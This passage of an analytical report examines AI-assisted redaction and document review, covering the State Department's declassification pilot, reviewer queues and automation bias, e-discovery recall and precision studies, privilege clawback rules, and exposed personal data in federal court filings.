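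By June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still labeled training data, checked samples, reviewed cables the model was unsure about and watched for new topics. The State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) states that in 2024 the department used the model on cables from 1999. The department still called the project a pilot and was exploring its use on other records. This report appears to be the latest detailed account of the project. The committee of historians that advises on declassification, which served as an outside check, now has no members and has stopped work, according to the American Historical Association.

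The project is only a partial model for redaction, because its decisions cover whole cables. Stein told the advisory committee in 2023 that the department was "not at the point of applying redactions, yet". The department's tools worked well on names and email accounts but could not handle exemptions that depend on foreseeable harm.

### The reviewers' workload

Suppose an agency has a million spans to decide and escalates 8% of them. At one minute each, reviewing them takes 1,333 hours, nearly a year's work for one person who spends 1,500 hours a year on review. The $5 review in the earlier examples paid for seven and a half minutes of a contract attorney's time. At that pace, the same queue would take one person almost seven years.

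| Share escalated | Spans | Hours at 1 minute each | Hours at 7.5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 167 | 1,250 |
| 8% | 80,000 | 1,333 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 3,333 | 25,000 |

Grouping spans by document saves reviewers a lot of time. Say the 80,000 spans come from 20,000 documents, and a reviewer needs two minutes to read a document and 15 seconds to decide a span. Reading each document once and deciding all its spans together takes 1,000 hours, compared with 3,000 hours if the software sends each span to a different person who has to read the document first.

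The choice of model also matters, because models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audits and measured how many cases a clinician would have to review for 76% of the final results to be right. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. On a million spans, a gap of that size would be 96,000 reviews, or 1,600 hours at a minute each. An agency comparing redaction systems should therefore ask each vendor how many spans agency staff would have to review to reach a given miss rate.

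### When the queue grows too long

If a queue receives even slightly more than its reviewers can handle, the backlog keeps growing. Ten reviewers who each decide 1,800 spans a week can handle 18,000. If 20,000 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 2,000 a week, and after a year a new span waits almost six weeks. With 16% fewer reviewers throughout that year, the wait would reach about 17 weeks.

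Full-time FOIA staff at the largest US agencies fell by 16% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, while those agencies' backlogs rose 27%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report* (2026). *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring an AI tool from Google, while the Interior Department uses AI tools from Microsoft and the Justice Department uses ones from Veritone.

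If nobody decides which cases go first, lawsuits may determine the order. At the State Department, requests in litigation are about 1% of all FOIA requests but take up about 90% of reviewers' resources, according to its 2025 report. Most of those suits are about missed deadlines, so a long queue leads to more lawsuits, which make the queue longer.

It is better to review cases in order of how much expected harm each minute of review would prevent. In the earlier cost example, letting the system decide alone had an expected cost of $47.50 for the date in Maya's email and $20 for the recommendation. If the date takes one minute to check and the recommendation takes ten, a flawless reviewer prevents $47.50 of harm per minute on the date and $2 on the recommendation. If 300 similar paragraphs of talking points depend on one legal question, and each has an expected cost of $20, a two-hour meeting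 that settles the question prevents $6,000 of harm, or $50 per minute, so the meeting should come first.

This kind of ranking can leave some cases unreviewed forever. Many of these will be spans the system proposes to withhold, because each wrongly hidden sentence counts as a small harm. Reserving part of each week's review time, say a tenth, for the oldest cases prevents this with only a modest delay to the others.

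An agency can also shorten the queue by changing a rule. Since June 2026, other agencies no longer have to refer classified State Department information from 2006 or earlier to the department before releasing it, except for some exempted categories, according to a notice from the federal Information Security Oversight Office, ISOO (2026). The same approach works for spans. If reviewers have released 500 office phone numbers in a row, someone with authority should write a rule that takes office phone numbers out of the queue.

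An overloaded agency should avoid keeping every case in the queue and letting reviewers speed up until they are barely reading. The records would still show that a person had approved each decision.

### Reviewers who see the machine's suggestion

A suggestion helps reviewers work faster if it directs them to the right sentence. They may also accept it without much thought, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This bias is hard to detect from the usual statistics. Suppose a system proposes to release 1,000 spans, 20 of which need withholding. A reviewer who reads all of them carefully might catch 18. One who reads a quarter of them and accepts the rest would catch about five. The careless reviewer agrees with the system about 99.5% of the time and the careful one 98.2%, so a manager who judges the system by its agreement rate would rate it higher after the careless review.

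This makes the State Department's 99.5% harder to interpret. The team loaded the model's predictions into the software that reviewers use, but Stehle and colleagues do not state whether reviewers could see a prediction while checking it. The reviewers did not accept everything, since they rejected about 170 of the 405 exemptions in the second check. But they knew that the department rarely exempts a cable, so they may have looked harder at proposed exemptions than at proposed releases.

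The HHS pilot shows how much checking an AI redaction system can create for people. In one case, its tool applied 148,813 redactions to 13,089 pages in just over eight hours. A person who spent ten seconds on each redaction would need 413 hours to check them all. HHS states that analysts review and approve all of the tool's suggestions, but it also reports that no name, address or identifying number remained visible "in the pages manually reviewed", which suggests that people read only some of the pages. It doesn't report how many they read or how much text the tool hid wrongly. The department puts the error rate below 5% without defining an error. If 5% of the redactions in this case were wrong, the file would contain about 7,400 mistakes.

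HHS is also using the tool for the first level of review so that analysts can concentrate on the second. Robles (2026), in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, reported on the pilot at the end of November. If two people used to read each page, the second could catch what the first had missed, but now the analyst may be the only person who reads it. *L’IA va aider l’État américain à noircir ses documents* (24matins, 2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection officers will likewise keep the final decision on what to black out. The protection this gives depends on how long they have for each page.

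Several ways of arranging the review keep the person's judgment independent. The hours below assume 80,000 escalated spans at one minute each, plus another minute for a sixth of them, where two answers differ.

| Design | Hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the suggestion first | 1,333 or fewer | May accept it without reading |
| Reviewer decides first, then sees the suggestion if it differs | About 1,560 | Saves no time on easy spans |
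| Two people decide separately, and a third settles differences | About 2,890 | Doubles the labor |

The third design is a blind second reading. Two readers, like two models, will make some of the same mistakes, because a span that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The third person would also have many disagreements to settle, since even the two FOIA lawyers in Baron and colleagues' study disagreed on one paragraph in six.

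The second design is best for most escalated spans because it provides an independent human answer for about 17% more labor, and comparing that answer with the system's takes no extra work. The reviewer should see the context, the rule and the question from the start, but the software should hide the score and the provisional action until the reviewer has answered. A blind second reading makes more sense for the few spans where one miss could put someone in danger, such as a witness's address.

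An agency can also measure over-reliance directly by mixing in spans whose correct treatment is already settled, attaching wrong suggestions to some of them, and counting how often reviewers correct those suggestions. These test spans must never reach the released file. If reviewers correct 90% of the wrong suggestions on Monday morning but only 50% on Friday afternoon, their workload may be part of the problem.

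### Options between release and blackout

For many doubtful spans, an agency can reveal part of the information by replacing a detail with a general description, such as "[birth date, 2011]" or "[name of applicant's doctor]". The journalist then knows what kind of information is missing and can judge whether to contest the deletion. The brackets mark the deletion, as FOIA requires. But a description can also reveal what the agency meant to withhold. For example, "[Proposal to raise the income limit]" would reveal most of the recommendation about Maya's grant.

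Consistent pseudonyms preserve more information than black boxes. If every mention of Maya becomes "Applicant 1", a reader can see that the agency refused the same person three times. But the pseudonym also connects clues from different emails, such as her deafness and the island she lives on, so a neighbor could recognize her. Using a different pseudonym in each release limits this risk, though it also prevents honest readers from following a case over time.

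Restricted access works in lawsuits, where a confidentiality order can let the opposing side read a document without making it public. It works poorly under FOIA. The State Department, for example, posts online nearly everything it releases under the act, so a document released to one requester is soon available to everyone.

Some text is sensitive only for a while. The recommendation in Maya's email may be harmless once the budget is out, so the agency can withhold it provisionally and set a review date for the following week. The software has to reopen the case on that date, because reviewers are unlikely to remember one sentence among thousands. Reopened cases go back into the reviewers' queue, so a review date saves work only if the answer has become obvious by then.

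Sometimes the quickest way to resolve a doubt is to ask someone outside the agency. If the journalist only wants to know about income limits, she may agree to leave applicants' personal details out of her request, and then nobody needs to decide whether "3/14/11" is a birth date. The State Department reports that it has been talking to requesters more about the scope of their requests. Maya's parents could also say what the date is and whether they object to its release. The agency would consider their answer but still make the decision itself. However, contacting the affected person is slow and can cause harm, for example if a letter about an old complaint reaches a household where the person complained about still lives.

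### When no one can review in time

In declassification, records that nobody reviews by the deadline are released by default. Stehle and colleagues describe missing the deadline for a year's cables as a national security risk. That gives the State Department a strong reason to pay for reviewers and better software. Under FOIA, by contrast, an unreviewed record stays in the agency, and the delay harms the requester. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record high in fiscal year 2025, when the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request.

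The right default depends on the span. If wrongly releasing a span could cause someone irreversible harm, the system should withhold it and release the rest of the document. This applies to birth dates, home addresses and the names of witnesses. The system should label the span "not yet reviewed" and give a review date and a way to request an earlier one. Citing an exemption would be misleading when no one has decided that it applies. FOIA has no exemption for text that an agency has not had time to read, so the requester should be able to treat the label as a delay and challenge it in court.

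If no reviewer has decided by the deadline, the system should release the span when the worst likely result of a wrong release is minor, as with an office phone number or an outdated policy suggestion. Otherwise, a shortage of reviewers would keep information secret without anyone having decided that it should be. If the span may be legal advice in a lawsuit, the party should withhold the whole document and tell its opponent that the review is unfinished, because disclosing even one paragraph to the opponent can affect the outcome of the case. In a court filing, the filer can shorten a date that may be a birth date to its year, which hides very little if it turns out to be the date of a letter.

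In Maya's case, the agency would send the journalist the email on time with the published limit visible, Maya's name withheld for privacy, and "not yet reviewed" over the date and the recommendation. If the review deadline passes and nobody has looked at them, the agency should release the recommendation unless a named official gives a written reason to withhold it. It should keep withholding the date, but move the case to the front of the queue and publicly count it as overdue.

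## What legal document review shows about precision and recall

Since the 1980s, lawyers have been measuring how well people and software sort documents. Most of their studies concern searches for relevant documents, where higher recall means that the opponent receives more, whereas in a search for privileged documents it means that the opponent receives less. Suppose Maya Ortega's family sues the education agency. If the agency's lawyers overlook the email about her grant in the relevance review, the family loses a piece of evidence, but if they overlook it in the privilege review, the family may read a recommendation that the agency was entitled to withhold.

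The two reviews are also linked, because usually only responsive documents go on to privilege review. Suppose 5% of responsive documents are privileged and the privilege review catches 90% of those. A party that finds 6,000 responsive documents will hand over 30 privileged ones by mistake. If better software finds 9,000, the party will hand over 45, even though its privilege review is just as accurate.

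### Early studies of relevance

In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested skilled paralegals who searched the files of a legal case by keyword. For each of 51 requests, the paralegals kept searching until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports that their average recall was 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of the documents they saw were relevant, which gave them no reason to suspect that they were missing so many others. Someone who checks only the black boxes in a redacted file has the same problem, because the boxes don't show how many names are still visible.

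Blair and Maron argued that the paralegals could not have found much more even if they had known how much was missing. Another researcher, Gerard Salton, replied that broader searches would have raised recall but lowered precision.

Later evidence came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has teams test search methods on shared collections. One collection in 2009 held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron. Grossman and Cormack studied five mock requests for which two teams, the company H5 and the University of Waterloo, had combined software with human reading. The teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the documents for each request. Law students or professional reviewers separately labeled samples of about 7,000 documents. Grossman and Cormack used these labels to estimate how well a full manual review would have done. A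 senior lawyer ruled on any label that a team appealed.

| Subject of request | Recall, with software | Recall, manual | Precision, with software | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
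| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was statistically significant, but the difference in average recall was not. Grossman and Cormack chose these two of the eleven teams because they expected them to beat manual review, and Cormack had taken part in Waterloo's entry. The results therefore show what a good software-assisted review can achieve, and a typical one may do worse. They also show that manual review can be unreliable, since its recall ranged from 25% to 80%.

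Grossman and Cormack then examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They classed 65% of these as plain mistakes, 31% as misreadings of the senior lawyer's guidelines and only 4% as debatable. For example, a reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction had rejected an email containing the words "I'll be shredding". The sample probably exaggerates the share of plain mistakes, because it includes only documents on which the senior lawyer had overruled the reviewer. Even so, an agency that double-checks only its difficult redactions will overlook such errors.

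### The Redgrave study and its reanalysis

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two products from the company Relativity, a generative AI tool called aiR for Review and an older machine-learning tool. The test used 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry records. Keeling calls the collection deliberately difficult in *Results Are In*, his own account of the study. According to a summary republished by Conventus Law, a document was responsive only if it contained evidence about complying with, violating or recklessly disregarding federal requirements.

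Lawyers wrote instructions for the generative tool, which labeled every document. In the other process, managed review, the older tool ranked the documents and contract lawyers read 34,409 of them in that order. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports a review team of 24. A subject expert independently read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

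| | Generative tool | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Documents selected from the sample | 224 | 120 |
| Of these, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Recall of relevant documents | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |

Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed Redgrave's data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and concluded that the managed review and the generative tool had performed different tasks. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a contract lawyer then agreed, while the generative tool's selections counted without anyone's agreement. The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so the managed review could not have exceeded about 66% recall with any software.

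Cormack and Grossman therefore compared the tools under the same conditions.

| Recall of relevant documents | Generative tool | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| A contract lawyer must agree | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software decides alone | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because the older tool had selected 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, and only about 9% of those would have been responsive by the expert's standard. Cormack and Grossman concede that using the tool this way would probably cost too much. Comparing the tools when they select similar numbers of documents supports their conclusion better. The remaining differences are then within the margin of sampling error, which is wide because the expert found only 73 responsive documents.

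Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Keeling's account appears on Relativity's website, while Cormack and Grossman recommend CAL and S-CAL, two methods they developed. The study covers only one case, which was so heavily publicized that a language model may have learned about it in training. Redgrave has not disclosed its instructions to the tool, and Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman how much the tool would cost to run on a larger collection.

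The generative tool may still save labor. Its workflow took about 18 hours of attorney time, according to the summary on Conventus Law. S-CAL needs people to label 2,000 documents. *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* (Vinjumur, 2018) cites a large review in which attorneys averaged 14.8 documents an hour. At that pace, the labeling would take about 135 hours.

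### Choosing a point on the curve

The generative tool sorted documents into a few categories, which gave lawyers two workable settings. The liberal setting, which included documents marked "marginal" and those the tool had failed to process, produced the 87.7% recall. The strict setting included only "responsive" and "highly responsive" documents. Cormack and Grossman found no principled way to choose between the two.

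S-CAL instead ranks the whole collection and estimates how many responsive documents lie at each depth. It can make these estimates because the 2,000 documents that people label are a weighted statistical sample. The result is a gain curve, which plots the number of responsive documents found against the number selected. Lawyers can use its slope to work out how many irrelevant documents they would select for each additional responsive one. If 50 of the next 500 documents are responsive, each comes with nine irrelevant ones, but further down the ranking, where only 5 in 500 are responsive, each comes with 99.

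An agency needs the same information to weigh misses against over-redactions. In the FOIA example, where a miss is 40 times as bad as an over-redaction, the agency should keep withholding until only about one in 41 of the next spans needs protection. It can find that point on a curve, but a product that labels spans only "sensitive" or "possibly sensitive" offers just two points, and the right one may be far from both. Generative AI in general doesn't have this limit, because developers can get finer scores from a language model, for example by asking it the same question several times.

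### When reviewers disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, the number of documents both select divided by the number either selects. In the Redgrave sample, the contract lawyers selected about 124 documents and the expert 73, with 48 in common, so their overlap was 48 / 149, or 0.32. Overlap with the expert was higher for both the generative tool's strict setting (0.42) and S-CAL (0.36), which the contract lawyers had trained.

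Cormack and Grossman also collected results from earlier studies. Overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When a state archivist judged the same records twice, the overlap between the two rounds ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the question. It was 0.64 for deciding which records were restricted, the question closest to redaction.

These figures limit the recall anyone can expect. If two reviewers select the same number of documents, the recall and precision of one measured against the other are both 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

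| Comparison | Overlap | Recall and precision |
|---|---|---|
| Two professionals, lowest result | 0.16 | 27% |
| Two professionals, highest result | 0.35 | 52% |
| One archivist twice, restricted records | 0.64 | 78% |
| One archivist twice, highest result | 0.81 | 89% |

A system that perfectly copied the archivist's first decisions on restricted records would have a recall of about 78% against the archivist's second decisions. If a vendor claims 95% recall on similar material, the labels may have been unusually consistent, or the system may have learned one person's habits. The two FOIA lawyers in Baron and colleagues' study had an overlap of 0.68, but between a third and a half of the paragraphs they reviewed were exempt, which makes a high overlap easier to reach.

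A 2010 study by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot shows how much reviewers' scores depend on which labels are treated as correct. Two teams independently reviewed 5,000 documents from a collection that Verizon had already searched for a Justice Department merger inquiry. They disagreed on 1,487 of them, and a senior Verizon lawyer settled each disagreement. Grossman and Cormack calculated the teams' scores against both the settled labels and Verizon's original selection.

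| | Settled labels: recall | Settled labels: precision | Original selection: recall | Original selection: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 77.1% | 60.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Team B | 83.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 18.3% |

The teams' decisions are the same in both halves of the table. Scores against the settled labels overstate both teams' performance, because any decision on which the teams agreed counts as correct. Scores against the original selection may understate it, since nobody had shown that the selection was right. Two software-assisted reviews had recall of 46% and 53% against the original selection, about the same as the human teams, and precision of 27% and 30%.

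Ordinary mistakes in the labels also lower a system's measured recall. In the 2009 TREC exercise, according to Vinjumur, appeals showed that 33% of the "relevant" labels and 3% of the "irrelevant" labels in one set were wrong. A flawless system graded against the uncorrected labels would have had a recall of 67%.

For material such as official advice or privileged text, a vendor should report who labeled the test documents, how often a second expert agreed, and the system's recall against each expert's labels. If the second expert would reach only 78% recall against the first expert's labels, an agency that demands 95% is rewarding the system for imitating the first expert.

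TREC dealt with disagreement by making one senior lawyer's reading final. Across 22 entries in the 2010 exercise, scores rose with the number of documents a team had read but showed no clear relationship with the time it had spent questioning that lawyer. So an official who settles interpretations for an agency may need to label examples as well as explain the rule.

### Measurements of privilege review

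Privilege depends on both who took part in a conversation and what they discussed. In an example from Vinjumur, an email from Enron's president to its general counsel about a pending lawsuit would be privileged. The same email would not be privileged if he had also sent it to a friend outside the business. A note from the general counsel saying only that he was resigning to spend more time with his family would not be privileged either.

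In 2010, TREC ran a privilege task on 455,449 Enron messages, counting each message and its attachments as one item. Reviewers' labels on a sample suggested that about 20,200 of them, or 4.4%, were privileged. Two teams submitted five entries, three of which appear below. One team submitted both narrow selections and broader ones covering anything "potentially privileged".

| Entry | Messages withheld | Recall | Precision |
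|---|---|---|---|
| First team, broadest selection | 54,927 | 71.5% | 26.4% |
| First team, best narrow selection | 13,737 | 27.1% | 40.2% |
| Second team | 2,961 | 7.2% | 49.4% |

The broadest selection would still have released about 5,800 privileged messages, while wrongly withholding around 40,000 others. It caught about 9,000 more privileged messages than the narrow selection but wrongly withheld 32,000 more ordinary ones, or roughly 3.6 for each extra privileged message caught. Judged only by the harm these errors do, it is better than the narrow selection if releasing a privileged message is more than 3.6 times as bad as withholding an ordinary one.

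Even 71.5% may be too high. The senior lawyer reread 40 messages that neither team had flagged and the first reviewer had cleared, and found that two were privileged. If that rate held for the nearly 400,000 messages that neither team flagged, roughly 20,000 more would be privileged, and the recall of the broadest selection would fall to about 36%. Forty messages are too few to establish this, but a recall estimate can change greatly depending on how many privileged messages nobody flagged.

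The reviewers were not very consistent either. When people at the same review firm judged 703 messages a second time, the two judgments matched on 87% of them. But reviewers marked 146 messages as privileged at least once and only 55 of those both times, an overlap of 0.38.

Vinjumur examined a random subset of the sample in which the senior lawyer had rechecked the first reviewers' decisions. The lawyer overturned 20 of 62 decisions that a message was privileged (32%) and 31 of 161 decisions that it was not (19%). The sample overrepresented messages that the teams had flagged, so these rates don't apply to the whole collection, but they show that first reviewers made many errors in both directions on messages whose privilege was debatable.

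Vinjumur also had six people with legal training review Enron emails. Two were senior attorneys, who agreed on 77 of the 89 messages they both decided. At least one of them called 27 of those messages privileged, and both did for 15. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The two differed more in how often they were unsure. One declined to decide 22 of 132 messages and the other only 1 of 109. The second attorney decided 18 of the messages the first left undecided, and considered six of them privileged. If an agency asks its staff to escalate "when unsure", some will therefore escalate far more often than others.

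Each participant spent half an hour with a plain display and half an hour with one that highlighted people's roles, suggestive words and significant dates. Four participants' decisions could be compared with a senior attorney's. With the highlighting, recall rose for all four but precision fell for three of them, and they worked no faster. The highlighting may just have made them more willing to withhold. The two displays also showed different sets of emails, which may explain part of the change. Five of the six participants found the information about people most useful. One senior attorney said that reviewers normally look up roles on a sheet of paper.

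Software can find privileged documents that a keyword list misses, but it also flags many that aren't privileged. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) reports that a model set to find 75% of privileged documents had a precision of 58%. Among the flagged documents that contained none of the keywords, only 12% were privileged, so a lawyer would have to read about eight of these to find one that the keywords had missed.

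No one appears to have published a measurement of a current language model's recall on real privileged documents. The nearest study is a simulation by Google researchers, *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents reviewed an artificial collection and sent uncertain documents to attorneys. This cut the risk of losing privilege by up to 61% compared with letting the agents work alone, while attorneys saw fewer than a quarter of the documents. Sending a random quarter to flawless attorneys would prevent only about a quarter of the misses, so the agents seem to have been more uncertain about the documents they got wrong. But 61% is the best result from a preliminary simulation, and artificial documents may be easier to judge than real email.

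Sinha and colleagues also describe the danger of "trajectory collapse", in which an agent that works in several steps makes an early mistake and bases later decisions on it. If it decides at the start that a company's lawyer is an ordinary manager, for example, it could release all of that lawyer's advice. A system designer can't treat such errors as independent, and a reviewer who finds one should check every decision that relied on the same assumption.

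### Taking back a privileged document

A party that accidentally hands over a privileged document can often reclaim it, a process lawyers call clawback. Since 2008, under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case has not waived the privilege if the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Under Civil Rule 26(b)(5)(B), once the party notifies the opponent, the opponent must return, set aside or destroy the document and may not use it until the court settles the claim. An opponent that has already passed the document on must take reasonable steps to get it back.

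The explanatory note to Rule 502 accepts that screening with advanced software may count as reasonable, depending on the circumstances. A careless relevance review can also hurt a party's case. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2010 ruling from West Virginia in which the court found a waiver of privilege partly because the plaintiff had handed over more than 30% too many documents.

A party can avoid much of this argument by asking for an order under Rule 502(d). The court can then order that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege or work-product protection, and the order also applies in other federal and state proceedings. A private agreement between the parties binds only those parties unless the court makes it part of an order.

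Clawback lowers the cost of a miss. In the lawsuit example from Oard and colleagues, a miss cost $2,000 and a wrongly withheld document $5,000, which put the threshold for withholding at 71%. If clawback prevented four-fifths of the harm, the cost of a miss would fall to $400 and the threshold would rise to 93%. The party would hand over more documents, including more that its opponent was entitled to see.

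The remedy is imperfect even in court, because an opposing lawyer who has read about a party's strategy can't forget it. But the party knows who has the document, and a judge can penalize anyone who uses it. FOIA has no comparable procedure. An agency can ask a journalist to return the email about Maya, but by then strangers may have copied it from a website. Rule 502 also restores only a legal protection against use in court, and no ruling about waiver can undo the harm of people knowing Maya's birth date. An agency releasing records to the public should therefore not reuse a law firm's threshold, even if both use the same software.

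### Applying these results to public release

Grossman and Cormack regard a recall of about 70% as the best a relevance review can reasonably achieve, given how often reviewers disagree. Discovery law allows such gaps because it balances completeness against cost, but a redaction system with 70% recall on victims' names would publish 30 of every 100 names.

Repetition also makes a miss matter less in document review and more in redaction. A party that overlooks one responsive email may still hand over a reply that quotes it, so the opponent learns the same facts. In a public release, a reply that repeats Maya's name gives the system another chance to expose her. Two systems with the same recall can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether the documents they miss repeat one another.

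Most legal studies also count whole documents, while redaction works on spans of text. If a system catches each name 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a document with 20 names has only a 67% chance of having them all hidden. An agency that reads "98% recall" in a vendor's report needs to know whether it refers to names or to documents. In a file of 1,000 such documents, 98% recall on names would leave about 330 with at least one name exposed, while 98% recall on documents would leave about 20.

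## How court and government releases have failed

Protected text sometimes reaches the public because a reviewer fails to recognize it or misapplies the rule. It can also get out after someone has correctly decided to withhold it, if an agency redacts one copy of a document but not another, or draws a black box that leaves the text in the file. US federal court filings and the Justice Department's release of its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, contain examples of all four failures.

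### Identification numbers in court filings

Rule 5.2 and its counterparts for criminal and bankruptcy cases allow a filer to show only the last four digits of a Social Security number. The Federal Judicial Center's *Unredacted Personally Identifiable Information in Federal Court PACER Documents* (2026) measures how often filers show more. The Center, the research arm of the federal courts, searched nearly 4.7 million documents from 37 days of 2022. It found 22,391 exposed Social Security and taxpayer numbers in 4,525 documents, or about one document in 1,040. Filers had tried and failed to conceal a third of the numbers. The Center does not attribute these errors to AI.

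Seventeen documents held 45% of the exposed numbers, an average of nearly 600 each, while the other 4,508 documents averaged fewer than three. Fixing those 17 would still leave at least one exposed number in 99.6% of the affected documents. A court should count numbers to learn how many people are at risk and documents to learn how many filers need help.

The Judicial Conference (2026), the federal courts' policymaking body, summarizes the Center's follow-up work in a proposed report to Congress. About half of the affected documents were financial papers such as tax records, bank statements, payroll records and credit checks. Filers usually attach these as exhibits. Someone else wrote them, often for a purpose that required the full number, and a lawyer who has carefully redacted a brief may not read every page of an attached tax return.

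Only about a third of the affected cases involved anyone representing themselves, so lack of a lawyer doesn't explain most of the problem. The numbers in those cases were also more likely to be exempt from the rule or to belong to someone who had waived its protection. In the district courts, 88% of the exposed numbers were in civil cases, though a few huge files could account for much of that figure.

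The rate seems to have fallen slightly, from 0.14% of documents in the Center's previous study to 0.10% in the 2022 sample. The earlier study found at least one Social Security number in 5,437 of 3.9 million records from one month of 2013, according to a 2022 letter from Senator Ron Wyden to the judiciary. Wyden also complained that the judiciary had produced only three reports on its privacy rules, in 2009, 2011 and 2022, although Congress had required one every two years.

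### If a tool removed every number

A program that deleted everything shaped like a Social Security number would also delete many numbers that the rules allow. Of the Social Security numbers that the Center found, 72% appeared to break the rules, 22% appeared to be exempt, and 6% belonged to people who had waived protection by filing their own number. If these shares hold for all 22,391 numbers, the program would have prevented about 16,100 apparent violations and deleted about 6,300 permitted numbers. Measured against the rules, its precision would be 72%, even if it never mistook an invoice number for a Social Security number.

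Most of those extra deletions would do little harm, because few readers of a court file need anyone's full Social Security number. Publishing a number that the rules exempt from redaction can also be dangerous. A thief can use a number from the official record of a state-court proceeding, which is exempt, as easily as one from a tax return.

Automatically deleting exempt numbers can still cause problems. A judge reviewing a state court's decision may need an exact copy of that court's record, and an altered copy could mislead the judge about what the state court saw. Many bankruptcy specialists whom the Center surveyed opposed removing even the last four digits of a debtor's Social Security number from bankruptcy forms. Some of these forms also require an employer's full identification number, so a program that removed every such number would make them defective.

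A better tool would stop the filing and ask whether an exemption applies. If one does and the court has authorized it, the court could keep the full record under restricted access and post a version without the number online. People about to publish their own number should get a plain warning first, since some may never have heard of the rule.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Suppose a tool finds all 4,525 affected documents but also flags 1% of the others. It would stop about 47,000 harmless filings, or about ten for every filing that contains an exposed number. Filers would soon learn to click past the warnings.

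### Addresses, children and parties

The Center also looked for minors' names and, in criminal cases, home addresses, of which the rules allow only the city and state. The percentages in the last column refer to exposed items rather than documents.

| Exposed item | Share of documents | Share that appeared to break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number, all courts | 0.10% | 72% |
| Minor's name, civil cases | At least 0.13% | About half |
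| Minor's name, appeals | At least 0.09% | About half |
| Home address, criminal cases in district courts | 2.7% | 63% |
| Home address, criminal appeals | 2.8% | 78% |

The address figures come from two random samples of 10,000 documents. If the first sample is typical, about 13,000 of the 484,203 criminal district-court documents in the Center's collection show a home address. Home addresses have no fixed format and often look like the address of a business or a crime scene, so they are harder to search for than nine-digit numbers. Addresses were also among the items OpenAI's Privacy Filter was worst at finding.

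Nearly all the exempt addresses in the district courts were in charging documents, warrants, affidavits and investigative papers from before the charge. A redaction tool must therefore identify the type of document before it can apply the rule, because "412 Elm Street" looks the same in an exempt search warrant as in a later motion that should have shown only the city.

Courts have not agreed on how to handle the names of parties. Social Security and immigration cases often contain medical histories and other private details, so the rules limit online access to the files. But the judges' opinions in these cases are public, and search engines often list them. A committee of the Judicial Conference has suggested since 2018 that opinions use only a person's first name and last initial, as in "Maya O."

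Few courts follow this suggestion. More than two-thirds of the district-court documents that the Center sampled in Social Security cases gave the person's full name, as did more than 90% of those in civil immigration cases. On appeal, the share was above 95% for both types of case. Only 27 of the 94 district courts had a redaction policy for Social Security cases, and nine had one for immigration cases. A more accurate name detector would not change much here, because the judges presumably know the names already and someone still has to decide whether to include them.

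The committee has asked for a legal analysis of whether its suggestion fits the case law on public access to courts. Until it receives that analysis, an AI tool that shortened every party's name would enforce a policy that most courts have not adopted.

### EasyFix and the courts' other remedies

The courts have built a small tool called EasyFix for these opinions. When a court sends an opinion to GovInfo, the government's public document site, EasyFix replaces the case name and party names in the accompanying metadata with the word "Unavailable", a fixed substitution that doesn't require AI.

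EasyFix can keep a person's name out of a list of cases, but not out of the opinion itself, where a full-text search engine could still find it. Most of the sampled opinions and orders contain full names, so EasyFix gives limited protection unless the judge also shortens the name in the text.

For ordinary filings, the electronic system now prompts filers with "have you redacted?" before they submit a document. This may help someone who forgot, but a filer who drew a black box over a number without deleting it will believe the number is gone and answer yes. Automated checks could catch both mistakes, and according to the Judicial Conference, the same committee has urged the courts' administrators to build them into the next version of the filing system.

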